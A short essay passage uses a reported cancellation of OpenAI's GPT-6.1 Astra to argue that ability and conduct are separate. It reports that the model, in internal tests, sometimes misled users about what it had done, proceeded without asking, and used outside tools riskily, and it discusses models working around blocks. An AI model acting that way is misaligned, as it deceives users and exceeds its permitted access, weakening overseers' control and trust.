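In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model wrote better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was better at completing complicated jobs on its own. But in internal tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done, went ahead without asking, or used outside tools and services when this could be risky.

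OpenAI evidently judged GPT-6.1 Astra's ability and conduct separately, and based its decision about public release on the model's conduct. In the rational-choice theorist's terms, the model was more skilful than the one before it but less fit to use. If "intelligence" included good conduct, OpenAI would have needed two other words, one for ability and one for conduct, to explain its decision.

Even here, ability and conduct are hard to separate completely. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it working when a task gets hard. A model that stops whenever it is blocked finishes fewer tasks, but one that tries every way around a block will sometimes do things it shouldn't. Recognising which workarounds are acceptable takes knowledge and judgement as well as good values, so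 part of what OpenAI tested as conduct may have been ability. The company still hopes to build later models on the same base model, which suggests that it expects further training to improve the conduct and keep most of the skill.
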